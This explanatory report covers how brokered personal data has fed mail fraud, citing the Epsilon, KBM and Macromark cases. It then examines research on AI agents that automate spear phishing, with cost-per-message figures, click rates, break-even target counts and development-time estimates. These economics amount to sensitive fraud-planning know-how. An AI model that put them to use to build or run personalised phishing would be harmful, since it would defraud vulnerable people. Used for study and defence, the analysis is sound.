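# How AI agents change the economics of fraud built on brokered personal data

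## What do data brokers sell, and how does it reach fraudsters?

A data broker is a company that collects and sells personal information about people with whom it has no direct relationship. Thousands operate in the United States. Some are well known, such as the credit bureaus Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, which sell other data alongside their credit reports. Many are small firms that resell lists they bought from others. Most buyers are ordinary businesses that want new customers or need to check who they are dealing with. Some buyers have been fraudsters, and some brokers have knowingly sold to them.

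Fraudsters buy personal data to commit targeted fraud, which means using information about people to choose victims or to tailor the scam to each person. Sending a fake prize letter to people who regularly enter sweepstakes is targeted fraud, even if every copy is identical.

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a multi-step task by itself, using tools such as web search and email. It can look a person up, compile what it finds and write that person an individual message for a few cents. How much this changes the costs and returns of targeted fraud depends partly on what data fraudsters could already buy, and how easily. The evidence on that is fairly good for the years before agents existed. It comes from criminal cases against three American companies and from Duke University researchers who tried to buy data from brokers themselves.

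### What brokers sell, and for how much

The most common product is the marketing list, which contains the names and contact details of people who share some trait. Brokers build these lists from public records, code inside mobile apps and companies that sell their customer records, and they infer information they cannot collect. The shared trait may be harmless, such as drinking a lot of coffee or listening to podcasts, or it may be old age, illness or debt. The industry calls a marketing list a lead list when the trait makes people promising prospects for a seller, as with a list of people who have answered sweepstakes mail.

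Sherman, Barton and colleagues spent a year trying to find out what such lists contain and who can buy them for *Data Brokers and the Sale of Data on U.S. Military Personnel* (2023). They were worried about foreign espionage, so they asked for data on soldiers and veterans. They contacted 12 brokers and bought eight files from three of them, using a U.S. web domain for some purchases and a .asia domain with a Singaporean internet address for others.

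| Order | Records | Price per record | Contents besides name and home address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broker 3, active-duty personnel | 5,000 | $0.20 | Email, branch or agency |
| Broker 3, friends and family of personnel | 5,000 | $0.20 | Email |
| Broker 3, personnel with health data | 15,000 | about $0.22 | Checkboxes for 15 ailments and conditions |
| Broker 4, active-duty personnel | 5,000 | $0.125 | Email, mobile number |
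| Broker 6, Washington area | 4,951 | $0.213 | Email, age, income, net worth, credit rating, religion, politics |
| Broker 3, .asia buyer | 5,000 | $0.32 | Email, mobile number |
| Broker 4, .asia buyer | 5,000 | $0.12 | Email, mobile number, home value, interest in gambling and in charities |
| Broker 6, .asia buyer | 5,048 | $0.25 | Email, net worth, credit rating, religion, ages of children |

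That is about 50,000 identified people for a little over $10,000. Detail adds little to the price. The cheapest file in the table is also one of the more detailed, and Broker 3 charged only about two cents more per name for health conditions than for contact details alone, though the health order was three times as large and may have been discounted. Other brokers advertised military lists at one cent a name for much larger orders.

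Lists of ordinary consumers can cost less than lists of soldiers. At the turn of 2026 the California Privacy Protection Agency fined Rickenbacher Data, a Texas firm that traded as Datamasters, $45,000 for failing to register as a data broker, not for anything a buyer did with the names. PPC Land, a marketing trade site, reported that the firm's lists started at $40 per thousand records with a minimum order of 5,000 names, so an order could cost as little as $200, or four cents a person. The agency's *Stipulated Final Order* reproduces the firm's counts by medical condition. For Alzheimer's disease, it had 435,245 postal addresses, 247,113 phone numbers and 86,758 email addresses. Other lists sorted people by age, perceived race, political views and banking activity, according to The Record's *CPPA fines data broker selling lists of Alzheimer's patients*. The agency's head of enforcement called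 the resale of Alzheimer's lists "a recipe for trouble", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *California Shuts Down Health Data Resales By Unregistered Brokers*.

People-search sites are brokers that sell reports on named individuals to the public. The buyer of a report starts with a name and gets addresses, phone numbers and relatives, whereas the buyer of a list starts with a trait and gets names. List prices are a poor guide to what these reports cost, because answering one query at a time is a different business from shipping 5,000 rows in a file. Sherman and colleagues bought only lists, and the Datamasters case also concerned lists, so neither source includes a price for looking up one person. That price matters because a fraudster who already has a name in mind needs the report and has no use for the list.

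Identity and credit files hold the details that banks and government offices ask for to verify someone's identity: Social Security number, date of birth, driver's licence number, and current and former addresses. A credit file adds the person's accounts and repayment history. The California Privacy Protection Agency's industry advisory *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026) confirms that the data circulating among brokers can include Social Security and driver's licence numbers. Some companies in this business don't provide the file and only sell a service that tells clients whether the details match. The "credit rating" column in a marketing list gives much less detail, only a single attribute next to a name.

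Brokers themselves rely on Social Security numbers. In August 2026 California's privacy agency ordered a broker to pay $116,490, partly because it had required Californians to supply part of their number before they could opt out of the sale of their data, according to the law firm Orrick's *CalPrivacy fines data broker for alleged opt-out and registration violations* (2026). Good public prices are scarce for both identity files and people-search reports, so marketing lists are the only one of the three products with a reasonably well-established price, between one and thirty-odd cents a person.

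### How fraudsters get hold of it

Some data sellers know that their buyers are fraudsters. Troy Murray sold Jamaican and other lottery fraudsters a lead database with the names and personal information of more than seven million elderly Americans, according to court documents that the U.S. Department of Justice summarises in an overview of its elder-fraud cases. Murray agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud. The Epsilon, KBM and Macromark cases also involve knowing sales and are much better documented.

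Other sellers do not ask. Sherman and colleagues found that controls varied from broker to broker. Two brokers turned them down because they had no website and were not a "verified" company. A seller of location data would not supply it for military sites. Two brokers wanted a nondisclosure agreement before they would talk, and another asked whether the team planned to publish, which protected the brokers more than the people in the files. Broker 4 told the researchers that it would have to verify their identity unless they paid by wire instead of credit card. They paid by wire, and Broker 4 sent the file without further questions. None of the three sellers refused because the buyer used a .asia domain, although Broker 4 hinted at an internal rule against selling financial data to unverified customers.

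According to a footnote, the wire transfers went through Duke University and carried its name. A broker who looked at the payment would have seen a respectable buyer, which weakens this evidence a little. The exercise also measured how easily a stranger could buy, not how often fraudsters do. A fraudster who buys from a broker that doesn't check its buyers leaves a normal invoice, and nobody has a reason to look at it until something else exposes the fraud. For that reason, sale without checks is probably the hardest of the three routes to measure.

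The remaining route is a breach, in which somebody steals or leaks personal records from an organisation and then trades or posts them without its consent. Brokers are attractive targets because they keep so much data in one place, as the 2017 theft from Equifax showed. Sherman and colleagues cite a NATO research centre's judgement that brokers' security practices are often "insufficient". A broker can refuse to sell to a suspicious customer, and a regulator can fine a broker who doesn't, but neither can control a stolen file that is already in circulation.

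### Epsilon, KBM and Macromark

Epsilon Data Management, based in Irving, Texas, was one of the largest marketing companies in the world. Its data business in Colorado pooled records from its clients, who paid for lists and generally also handed over information about their own customers. Epsilon's models compared a client's customers with a database of about 100 million households and picked out the people most likely to respond to the client's next mailing. The models relied mainly on data from other clients in the same industry, so Epsilon set up sales units that each tried to sign many clients from one industry. Around 2005 it created the Direct to Consumer unit, for companies that sold products through letters mailed to people's homes.

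Dozens of that unit's clients were running frauds. Sweepstakes mailers sent what looked like formal notices that the recipient had won a large sum and only had to pay a fee to collect it. Astrology mailers wrote that a psychic had a vision about the recipient and would share it, or send a unique charm, for a payment. The mailers printed these letters by the thousand and typically asked for about $20. People who paid received nothing of value. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2022) against two of the unit's managers, one manager describes a new client's business as taking $20 from a buyer and sending back 50 cents' worth of paper and postage.

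Epsilon settled in January 2021 through a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors file a criminal charge and later drop it if the company meets certain conditions. It admitted that from July 2008 to July 2017 its employees knowingly sold lists covering more than 30 million consumers to fraudulent clients. It agreed to pay $150 million, including $127.5 million for victims. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Marketing Company Agrees to Pay $150 Million for Facilitating Elder Fraud Schemes*, the names came partly from other fraudsters and partly from legitimate clients, including charities, so a person who had only donated to charity by mail could end up on a list sold to a psychic.

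The two managers went to trial. Robert Reger had built the unit and rose to senior vice president, and David Lytle recruited its clients. Both men's pay depended partly on sales. The indictment describes emails and conversations in which they and a colleague, identified as S.K., discussed clients they knew to be crooked. Reger wrote of one man who appeared in a Justice Department press release, "We all knew he was crooked." The indictment also alleges that in 2010 S.K. told Reger he was worried about an astrology client's false letters, and Reger replied that if S.K. dropped the account, someone else in the unit would take it over. S.K. kept the account. In 2014 a federal court ordered the client to stop committing mail fraud. By then or soon after, Epsilon had sold it data on more than two million people. Lytle noted in his sales log that another client used a "designated convict", a person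 whose name was on the mailing permits so that investigators would pursue him instead of the client.

In May 2024, a jury convicted both men of conspiracy, mail fraud and wire fraud after hearing from victims, Epsilon staff and two mail fraudsters who had been Epsilon clients, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Senior Executive and Former Sales Manager Convicted of Selling Data*. In September, the judge sentenced Reger to 120 months in prison and Lytle to 48. Both appealed. Konieczny (2026), in *10th Circ. Asked To Overturn Mail Scam Fraud Convictions*, reported that at a hearing that January, the appeals judges questioned the government's conspiracy case against the former business manager, which was Lytle's job.

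The trial also produced the best figures on how much a fraudster could take using brokered lists. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Epsilon Senior Executive and Sales Manager Both Sentenced for Selling Data* reports that one client bought nearly 100 lists from the unit and used them to take more than $23.7 million from more than 218,000 people. That is about $109 a victim, although the letters usually asked for about $20, judging by the cheques in the indictment. The average is higher because many victims paid repeatedly, including more than 12,000 who paid over 20 times each. If each payment was $20, they lost at least $5 million, which means 5–6% of the victims supplied about a fifth of the money. Their real share could be larger, because some may have paid many more than 20 times.

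KBM Group, which also ran a pooled database of more than 100 million households, did much the same from 2012 to 2018. According to a statement of facts that KBM accepted as true, included in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Notice of Agreement and Motion for Deferral of Prosecution* (2021), its staff supplied names to more than a dozen clients they knew were engaged in fraud. When one client sent sample letters promising each recipient a $45,000 cheque, the unit's general manager wrote back, "Who responds to this stuff?? Obviously we have those people."

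KBM's finance department checked a prospective sweepstakes client, found online complaints that the business was a scam, and refused it a line of credit, which held up the data. The same general manager and a vice president persuaded the finance controller to relent, and KBM supplied the client with more than 100,000 names. KBM also supplied an astrology client with over 350,000 names across several years, until a court order shut down the client's mailings in November 2014. A few months later, KBM signed a new client that the intermediary described as similar to the one the court had stopped. KBM agreed to pay $42 million, made up of $33.5 million for victims and an $8.5 million criminal penalty, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. KBM Group, LLC*.

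Macromark, in Connecticut, was a list broker, a go-between that arranges the sale or rental of other companies' lists for a commission. From 2005 to 2016 it found lists for fraudulent mailers and sold those mailers' own lists of victims to other mailers. To get names from the big pooled databases, its staff showed the database companies samples of the letters the client meant to send. The U.S. Department of Justice's *List Broker Pleads Guilty to Facilitating Elder Fraud Schemes*, about Macromark senior vice president Norman Newman, describes those samples as "clearly fraudulent", but the companies supplied the data anyway.

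*Data Brokers, Elder Fraud, and Justice Department Investigations* (Simmons and Sherman, 2022) recounts three incidents from the guilty plea of Macromark, a list brokerage. In 2012 a list owner refused to let Macromark use its list, telling an executive there about a man whose wife had Alzheimer's and believed she had won. In 2015 Iowa's attorney general warned Macromark that its clients were deceiving elderly Iowans. In 2016 a Macromark executive advised a client on how to restructure so that it could change names more easily. Macromark pleaded guilty in September 2020 and admitted that its lists had led to losses of at least $9.5 million. Its plea deal set a penalty of three years' probation and $1 million in forfeiture and fines, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *List Brokerage Firm Pleads Guilty To Facilitating Elder Fraud Schemes*.

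These cases show that brokered data has reached fraudsters at scale. They are weaker evidence of how much harm the data caused. Without Epsilon's help, the mailers would presumably still have sent letters, but to worse lists and with fewer replies, and nobody measured the difference. Every case involves the post, which is unsurprising because U.S. postal inspectors investigated all three companies and mail fraud leaves behind permits, printers' records and cheques. A fraudster who uses a list to make phone calls from abroad leaves far fewer records, so the lack of equally detailed cases about calls or email is only weak evidence that such uses are rare.

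### The best list for a fraud is the last fraud's victims

All three companies learned from their clients' frauds. Macromark admitted in its plea, which Simmons and Sherman quote, that the most effective lists for a fraudulent mailing were "lists made up of victims of other mass-mailing campaigns" with similarly deceptive letters. This is ordinary direct-marketing logic, since a person who has already mailed $20 to a stranger promising a prize has shown, better than their age or income could, that such letters work on them.

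List brokers sold lists of one fraudster's victims to other fraudsters as prospects. At Epsilon and KBM, this reuse happened through the database. A fraudulent mailer joined and handed over records of its customers, who were its victims. The model identified what those people had in common and found similar households. The next mailer in the same business bought that list, sent its letters, and added its own victims' records to the database. Each round gave the model more examples of people who pay. Epsilon strengthened the effect by grouping clients by industry, because the clients most similar to a fraudster in the data were other fraudsters.

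Data from a fraudulent client could stay in use after the client was shut down. In November 2014 a court stopped the Epsilon astrology customer whose letters had worried S.K. Less than a year later, the indictment alleges, Lytle offered another prospective client data modelled on that customer's victims, and mentioned that the customer "got popped" that year. In February 2016, according to Simmons and Sherman, two employees built a model for fraudulent clients using data from a client they knew had been shut down.

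The indictment's mail-fraud counts list cheques from victims. According to the indictment, one victim, identified as R.H., wrote cheques for $20 on 3 August 2016, $30 on 25 August, and $20 each on 3 and 7 September. The four cheques came to $90 in five weeks, and a bank would have had no particular reason to query amounts that small.

KBM conceded in its statement of facts that data from deceptive clients improved its modelling for legitimate ones. This made the fraudsters' business harder to give up. Simmons and Sherman complain that the settlements never required the companies to change the models that had learned from the frauds. That is a little harsh on KBM, which before the settlement had removed the data of clients it dropped from its database and brought in an outside consultant to check how it did so. But a model keeps what it learned from removed records unless the company rebuilds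 it, and the agreement does not mention rebuilding.

The models that ranked households by how likely they were to respond were statistical tools that predate today's language models by years. The letters were cruder still. KBM's astrology client wrote to "My dear <FirstName>", a placeholder that a mail-merge program replaced with a name from the list, and thousands of recipients got the same vision from the same psychic. So the fraudsters of 2010 already had cheap names and good predictions about who would pay, but they had no cheap way to write each victim a different letter.

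### What a fraudster does with the data

Personal data can serve a fraud in four ways, and most frauds use only some of them.

Brokered data can help fraudsters choose victims. The Epsilon and KBM models did little else. A history of entering sweepstakes, an interest in gambling, a medical condition or old age raises the odds that a given approach will succeed, and marketing lists are the product that includes these traits.

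Fraudsters need a working postal address, phone number or email address to reach a victim, so how much of a list they can use depends on how they make contact. Datamasters' Alzheimer's list had roughly five postal addresses for every email address, so a fraudster could use far more of it by post than by email.

Brokered data can also make a fraudster's story more believable. In a common family-emergency fraud, the caller pretends to be a grandchild who urgently needs money, so knowing a real grandchild's name helps a great deal. People-search reports cover relatives, which makes them a better source for that name than marketing lists. The mass mailers made little use of data in this way. Their letters claimed to be personal but contained no personal details beyond the recipient's name, and enough people paid anyway.

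The last use is passing identity checks. A fraudster who poses as the victim to deceive an institution, for instance to open a credit account or take over an existing one, usually needs the Social Security number, date of birth and former addresses in identity files. Fraud that persuades the victim to send the money doesn't require these details, as with the cheques that R.H. signed.

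## Why was targeted fraud expensive, and which costs do AI agents cut?

A separate letter to each person would probably have drawn more replies for the mass mailers, but somebody would have had to research and write every one, and most recipients would have thrown theirs away. One formula covers the choice:

Expected profit per person contacted = (click rate × conversion rate × payout) − (labour + data + sending + computing)

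The first bracket is the average income from one message. The click rate is the share of recipients who press the link or, for a letter or phone call, the share who reply. The conversion rate is the share of those people who then lose money, and the payout is what the fraudster gets from each victim. The second bracket is the cost of approaching one person, whether or not that person responds. A fraudster who first builds software also has a fixed cost, and the break-even size is the number of targets needed to earn that cost back.

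Labour used to make up most of the second bracket in spear phishing, which is sending a deceptive message written for one recipient. In *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) did the work by hand for four people and timed it. Research took an average of 23 minutes and 27 seconds per person, and writing each email took another ten minutes. At the average American wage of $34.55 an hour, that is about $19 a message. Their AI agent searched the web for each person and wrote the email for about four cents.

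Research probably accounts for most of the cost of a personalised phishing email produced by AI, because generating the text costs so little. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) reports a cost of $0.002 to $0.004 for generating one email from data already in hand. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, ran the whole process for 4,010 addresses at a German university. They spent $20 on web searches and estimated the computing at about $100 (50 hours on one graphics processor at $2 an hour), for a total of just under three cents an address. Extracting facts from web pages and turning them into profiles took about 59% of the computing time, and writing the emails took 22%.

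Agents do much less to reduce the other two running costs, sending and data. Heiding and colleagues estimate that sending costs about one cent an email, with or without AI, because spam filters block overused web domains and the sender has to buy new ones. Neither team paid for data, since one recruited volunteers and the other collected addresses from public web pages. A fraudster who buys names from a broker would also have to pay for the list.

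### Why targeting scaled badly

In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley sorted attacks by how their costs grow with the number of targets. An attack is scalable if doubling the number of targets far less than doubles the total cost. Generic phishing is scalable because it sends the same message to many people. Once the equipment is in place, ten million emails cost hardly more than five million, according to Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, which reported from a conference where Herley presented the paper. Spear phishing is not scalable, because every extra target needs extra research.

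Herley compared mass and targeted attacks using a documented spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and earned $2,800. If the campaign only broke even, it also cost $2,800. For the same money, an attacker who spends an hour at the minimum wage on each person can reach 386 people. To earn as much as the spammer, that attacker must make about 900,000 times as much per person, through a higher response rate, a larger payout or both. Personal messages do get more responses, but in an experiment Herley cited, 16% of people fell for a generic phishing email and 72% for a targeted one, a 4.5-fold increase that is far too small to make up the difference.

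The spammer could try to personalise instead. But the campaign earned $0.000008 an email, and by Herley's figure a 4.5-fold rise in responses would justify spending only about $0.00002 more on each. Personalising an email for three cents costs more than a thousand times that, so AI agents have not made personal messages cheap enough for a fraud that earns so little per email. They can help only where a message already brings in several cents on average.

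Herley concluded that a targeted attacker must look for people who have far more money than average and whose wealth is visible from outside. Fewer than 2% of Americans have more than the average wealth, so this attacker ignores nearly everyone. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), by Herley and Dinei Florêncio, points out that knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally get an attacker into a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth. This would explain why so many people who neglect basic security come to no harm.

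At three cents a person, an agent could search the web for information on a million people for about $30,000. Herley's reasoning implies that if labour becomes nearly free, smaller sums become worth stealing, and people of ordinary means start to get the targeted messages that only executives used to get. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) make the same argument for cyberattacks in general in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*. They write that attackers could reach many targets or put a lot of work into each one, but almost never both, because that work took human effort that language models now remove.

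Herley's paper also implies that the gains should shrink. Automated attacks turn whatever they steal into a commodity, so its price drops as more attackers join in. If many fraudsters adopt the same agents, each should expect lower payouts and more suspicious victims than the first adopter had.

### How an implausible story saves labour

The second argument comes from Herley (2012), *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* The email in which a stranger from Nigeria offers a share of a stolen fortune is a standing joke, and Herley asked why the senders don't claim to be from somewhere else. His answer is that the first email costs almost nothing, but every reply starts a long and laborious correspondence, which is wasted if the person backs out. A ridiculous story puts off nearly everyone who would back out later, so the few who do reply are unusually likely to pay.

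Herley treats this as a classification problem. A target is viable if the fraudster would end up with money from that person. Pursuing everyone is profitable only if the viable share of the population exceeds C / (G + C), where C is the cost of pursuing one person and G is the net gain from a viable one. If one person in a hundred is viable, the gain has to be at least 99 times the cost. Otherwise the fraudster has to choose targets by some visible sign, which gets much harder as viable people get rarer. In one of Herley's examples, the gain is nine times the cost and the fraudster can tell a viable person from a non-viable one 90% of the time. The most profitable plan reaches 82% of viable people when one person in ten is viable, but only 34% when one in a hundred is. A tenfold drop in the number of viable people therefore cuts the number of victims almost 24-fold.

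Training a better classifier takes many examples of past victims, which a fraudster with few victims doesn't have. Herley thought criminals were unlikely to pool their results because they compete with each other. The pooled databases at Epsilon and KBM gave them much of the same benefit.

If C falls to nearly nothing, the threshold C / (G + C) falls too, and pursuing everyone becomes profitable even if very few people are viable. The absurd story then costs more than it saves. Herley accepted that a less outlandish email would attract more viable people as well as more time-wasters, but time-wasters add little cost when an agent can answer them for a fraction of a cent. Cheap labour should therefore make the stories more plausible and lead to many more conversations that go nowhere. Mistakes also matter less. Carlini and colleagues point out that if 10% of automated attempts fail because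 the model made something up, the attacker loses only 10% of the value.

Data that helps fraudsters choose victims should lose some of its value, because choosing well matters less when a wrong choice costs almost nothing. Data that makes a story believable should keep its value. Both predictions depend on agents doing the work that follows a reply, because the cost C in Herley's formula covers every step until the fraudster has the money.

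### A worked model

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues put numbers into the formula in a 2024 preprint, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, and revised a few for the 2026 journal version. The click rates come from their own experiment with 101 volunteers. They set the payout at $136, an industry estimate of the average gain from a successful phishing attack. They found no credible figure for the conversion rate, so they borrowed three from legitimate marketing: 0.6% for property, 2.35% for the median industry and 7.9% for food and drink. An AI message costs them $0.05, with four cents for computing and one for sending.

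With the middle conversion rate, the fully automated emails, which 53.8% of recipients clicked, bring in

0.538 × $136 × 0.0235 ≈ $1.72 per message.

Subtracting the five-cent cost leaves $1.67 per message. Heiding and colleagues allow one minute of human time per AI message, so an hour yields about $100. They then subtract the $34.55 the fraudster could have earned in an ordinary job at American wages, which leaves $65.70. (Both versions print the formula with the five cents on the wrong side of the subtraction, but the published results can be reproduced only by treating it as a cost.) A negative figure in the table means an ordinary job at that wage would pay better.

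| | Generic email | Human expert | AI agent | AI agent, human edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click rate | 11.5% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 56.0% |
| Labour charged per email | 15 min | 30 min | 1 min | 4 min 24 s |
| Profit per hour, US wage, 0.6% conversion | −$34.2 | −$33.7 | −$11.2 | −$24.6 |
| US wage, 2.35% | −$33.1 | −$31.1 | $65.7 | $7.4 |
| US wage, 7.9% | −$29.6 | −$22.9 | $309.6 | $108.8 |
| $2.25 wage, 0.6% | −$1.9 | −$1.4 | $21.1 | $7.7 |
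| $2.25 wage, 2.35% | −$0.8 | $1.2 | $98.0 | $39.7 |
| $2.25 wage, 7.9% | $2.7 | $9.4 | $341.9 | $141.1 |

The $2.25 is a global average wage from the journal version. The preprint used the Russian average of $5.47, which lowers each of the last three rows by about $3.20. The last column doesn't follow from the averages. At 4 minutes and 24 seconds an email, the middle figure for US wages should be a loss of about $11. Heiding and colleagues probably calculated an hourly profit for each recipient and then averaged those profits, which would let the quickest emails raise the result.

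Heiding and colleagues spent roughly 260 hours building the tool, or five hours a week for a year. At $62 an hour, the average wage for a machine-learning engineer, that is $16,120. The preprint estimates that a fraudster would have to target 2,859 people to recover that cost at the high conversion rate, 10,213 at the middle one and 54,123 at the low one. The journal version, which assumes a lower wage, gives 2,832, 9,878 and 45,860, although its discussion section still has the old figure of 2,859. Heiding and colleagues conclude that AI can make large phishing campaigns up to 50 times more profitable.

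### Changing the assumptions

That conclusion depends heavily on the labour row. The human expert's result includes 30 minutes of work for every email, but everyone in the expert group got the same email, an invitation to join a research project that would suit almost any academic. Thirty minutes is close to what the team needed to research and write one individual message by hand, so the calculation combines the cost of a personalised email with the click rate of a shared one. If the half-hour is spread over the 24 people who received the shared email, the expert's result at US wages and middle conversion goes from a loss of $31 an hour to a profit of about $48, compared with $65.70 for the AI agent. The 15 minutes counted for each generic email are even harder to defend, since nobody rewrites a mass mailing for every recipient.

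The shared email worked because every recipient was a student or researcher, and Heiding and colleagues expect it would do badly with a more varied audience. They also overstate the AI agent's cost. By their own account the automated process needs no human time, yet they include one minute of it, which costs 58 cents at US wages, more than eleven times the combined cost of computing and sending. Without that minute, the agent makes a profit at US wages even at the lowest conversion rate.

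The conversion rates are the weakest part of the estimate. People who click on a grocery advertisement want groceries, and it isn't obvious what that tells us about people who click on a fake seminar invitation. Heiding and colleagues accept that the true rate could be higher, because people who fall for the first deception may be easier to deceive again, or lower, because some will notice the trick after clicking. The payout is also imprecise. They describe $136 as an average that includes attacks worth almost nothing, such as those that yield passwords that don't work. If so, multiplying it by a conversion rate partly counts the same failures twice, which would make the estimate too low. The $136 is at least close to the $109 per victim that one Epsilon client took.

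In a larger experiment, Czybik and colleagues emailed about 7,700 university staff, and 10.0% clicked on the automated personalized emails, against 4.1% for a generic email written by a person. Both rates are far below those in the smaller study. The table below keeps the $136 payout and the three conversion rates but uses the newer click rates, with three cents for computing and one cent for sending. It includes no labour cost for the AI emails. It also leaves out labour for generic mail, because 15 minutes of work spread over 10,000 messages comes to less than a tenth of a cent each.

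| Conversion rate | 0.6% | 2.35% | 7.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI personal email: income | $0.08 | $0.32 | $1.07 |
| AI personal email: profit after $0.04 | $0.04 | $0.28 | $1.03 |
| Targets needed to repay $16,120 | 387,500 | 57,700 | 15,600 |
| Generic email: income | $0.03 | $0.13 | $0.44 |
| Generic email: profit after $0.01 | $0.02 | $0.12 | $0.43 |
| Targets at which AI overtakes generic mail | 888,000 | 102,000 | 26,700 |

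The agent still earns a little over twice as much per person in every column, far less than 50 times. The break-even sizes are five to eight times those in the journal version. To break even in the middle column, a fraudster would need the public addresses of about fourteen universities the size of the one in the experiment. Generic mail doesn't need the tool, so the last row is the fairer test of whether building it pays.

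Profit per person is the right measure only if the fraudster is short of people to contact. If addresses are free and unlimited, the cost of finding each victim matters more, and generic email does slightly better on that measure. In the middle column, finding one victim takes about 1,040 generic emails, costing about $10, or about 430 personal ones, costing about $17. The order reverses once each address costs more than roughly one cent, because the generic mailer has to buy more than twice as many. At 20 cents a name, a typical price in the Duke purchases, the personal email still earns eight cents and the generic one loses eight. A fraudster who pays for data therefore has more reason to personalise than one who scrapes addresses for free, unless the purchase also covers many later mailings.

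From the same numbers, Herley's smallest sum worth stealing, which is the cost of a message divided by the chance that it produces a victim, is about $17 for the AI email. Czybik and colleagues also had a senior security researcher write 100 personal emails by hand, spending seven minutes on each, and 24% of recipients clicked. At American wages, the payout would have to be about $710 to cover that labour. At $2.25 an hour it would have to be only $48, if someone on that wage could write as well. So a fraudster with access to very cheap labour could already afford to target ordinary people by hand, but could not send many emails, because a person who spends seven minutes on each writes eight or nine an hour. The automated process took 45 seconds an email on one processor, and adding processors speeds it up.

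The comparison between methods is more reliable than the profits themselves, which all look too high compared with those of real spam. A generic phishing email earns 13 cents in the middle column, more than 16,000 times the income per email of the campaign that Herley described. That campaign advertised products, but the difference between such spam and phishing hardly explains so large a gap. The gap is partly due to Czybik and colleagues having the university's spam filter let their emails through, whereas a real mass mailing loses many of its messages on the way. More generally, Herley (2016) argues in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that if attacks cost almost nothing and reliably paid, criminals would use up every opportunity at once, and the puzzle would be why there is so little spam.

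### What a click is worth

Heiding and colleagues leave out the time it takes to turn a click into money, which they say probably makes their profit estimates too high. A click is worth the conversion rate times the payout, which is $3.20 at the middle rate (0.0235 × $136) and 82 cents at the low rate. Everything that happens after the click has to cost less than that on average for the fraud to make money, however good the email was. At American wages, $3.20 buys about five and a half minutes of work, and at $2.25 an hour it buys 85 minutes.

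About 42 of every 43 people who click never pay, so a fraud that needs a conversation with each of them quickly runs into the problem Herley describes, in which scammers lose time on people who won't pay. A fake login page that collects passwords avoids this problem because it needs no conversation. Scammers who pose as a relative or an investment adviser for weeks still face it, unless an agent can also do the talking.

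The other omission is cash-out, which means moving stolen money to where the fraudster can keep and spend it. Banks can reverse most transfers once somebody notices the fraud, so thieves who use stolen bank passwords recruit money mules, who receive the money in their own accounts and pass it on in a form that nobody can reverse. Herley reports that a mule is good for one or two transfers before they start to bounce, and that the business is limited by recruiting mules rather than by stealing passwords. This is also why stolen credentials sell for a tiny fraction of the balances behind them.

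Cash-out affects the formula in two ways, because mules take a share of the payout and the number of available mules limits how many successful thefts the fraudster can turn into money. Once the fraudster reaches that limit, sending more or better messages earns nothing extra. AI agents can then only reduce the cost of finding each victim, and they may not do even that compared with generic mail to free addresses. When victims send the money themselves, as with the sweepstakes letters and their $20 cheques, the payments are less likely to be reversed, but the fraudster still needs somewhere to receive them.

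### The cost of building the tool

Development is the one cost agents add. A fraudster can send emails with an ordinary mail program, but automating the research and writing requires building a system or getting one from somebody else. Heiding and colleagues stress that downloading an open model and typing requests into it is not enough, because the parts have to run together for thousands of targets. They think a motivated person with intermediate programming skills could build such a system in about the 260 hours they spent. Czybik and colleagues describe their own system as straightforward to implement.

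Those 260 hours probably overstate what a fraudster needs. They include support for models from several vendors and interfaces for analysis and reporting, which a fraudster needs less than a research team does. Coding agents, which are AI agents that write and test software, reduce the time further. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the best models already programmed better than most competitive programmers, and connecting a search service, a language model and a database is routine by comparison. The size of the saving is a guess until someone times a rebuild.

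The number of targets needed to break even rises and falls in proportion to the development cost. Heiding and colleagues found that doubling the cost to $32,240 raises the number in their best case from about 2,800 to 5,600. If a coding agent cut the work to 26 hours, development would cost $1,612, and the middle column of the second table would break even at about 5,800 people instead of 57,700. Adding the cost of names at four cents each, the price of the cheapest Datamasters list, would raise that to about 6,700, not far above the firm's minimum order of 5,000.

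Cheaper development matters most to small operations. A large one could already spread the $16,120 over a million targets, at 1.6 cents each. Selling or sharing a finished tool also spreads the cost, so each buyer pays only part of it. Neither cheaper development nor shared tools make a click worth more than $3.20, and a small fraudster who can now afford the software still has to handle the replies and get the money out.

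## How well do messages personalised by language models work?

Profit estimates for AI phishing start from a click rate, and the click rates for individually written AI emails come mainly from two experiments. In late 2024, Heiding and colleagues emailed 101 volunteers from universities, and 54% of those who got a fully automated message clicked its link. Czybik and colleagues emailed 7,741 employees of a German university, and 10% of those who got an automated personal message clicked. Much of the gap probably comes from how people came to be in each experiment and how much the researchers already knew about them.

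### The 101 volunteers

Heiding and colleagues recruited people with flyers on campuses and messages to university mailing lists, offering each a $5 gift card or a donation to charity. The sign-up form asked for each person's affiliation and main field, such as "computer science major at Stanford". The researchers told volunteers they would use these details to send targeted marketing emails, but did not mention phishing or that a server would record every click. A spreadsheet function then randomly assigned each volunteer to one of four groups.

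| Group | What people received | Clicked | Click rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | The same advertisement for a $320 research workshop | 3 of 26 | 12% | 4–29% |
| Human expert | The same invitation to apply as a research assistant | 13 of 24 | 54% | 35–72% |
| AI agent | A separate email for each person | 14 of 26 | 54% | 35–71% |
| AI agent, human edits | A separate email for each person, checked by a researcher | 14 of 25 | 56% | 37–73% |

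The counts are calculated from the published percentages. The last column shows the range of true click rates plausible for each count, and the ranges are wide because the groups were small. The AI emails clearly got more clicks than the control. It is much less certain that they did as well as the human experts' emails, because with groups this size the true click rates could easily differ by 25 percentage points in either direction.

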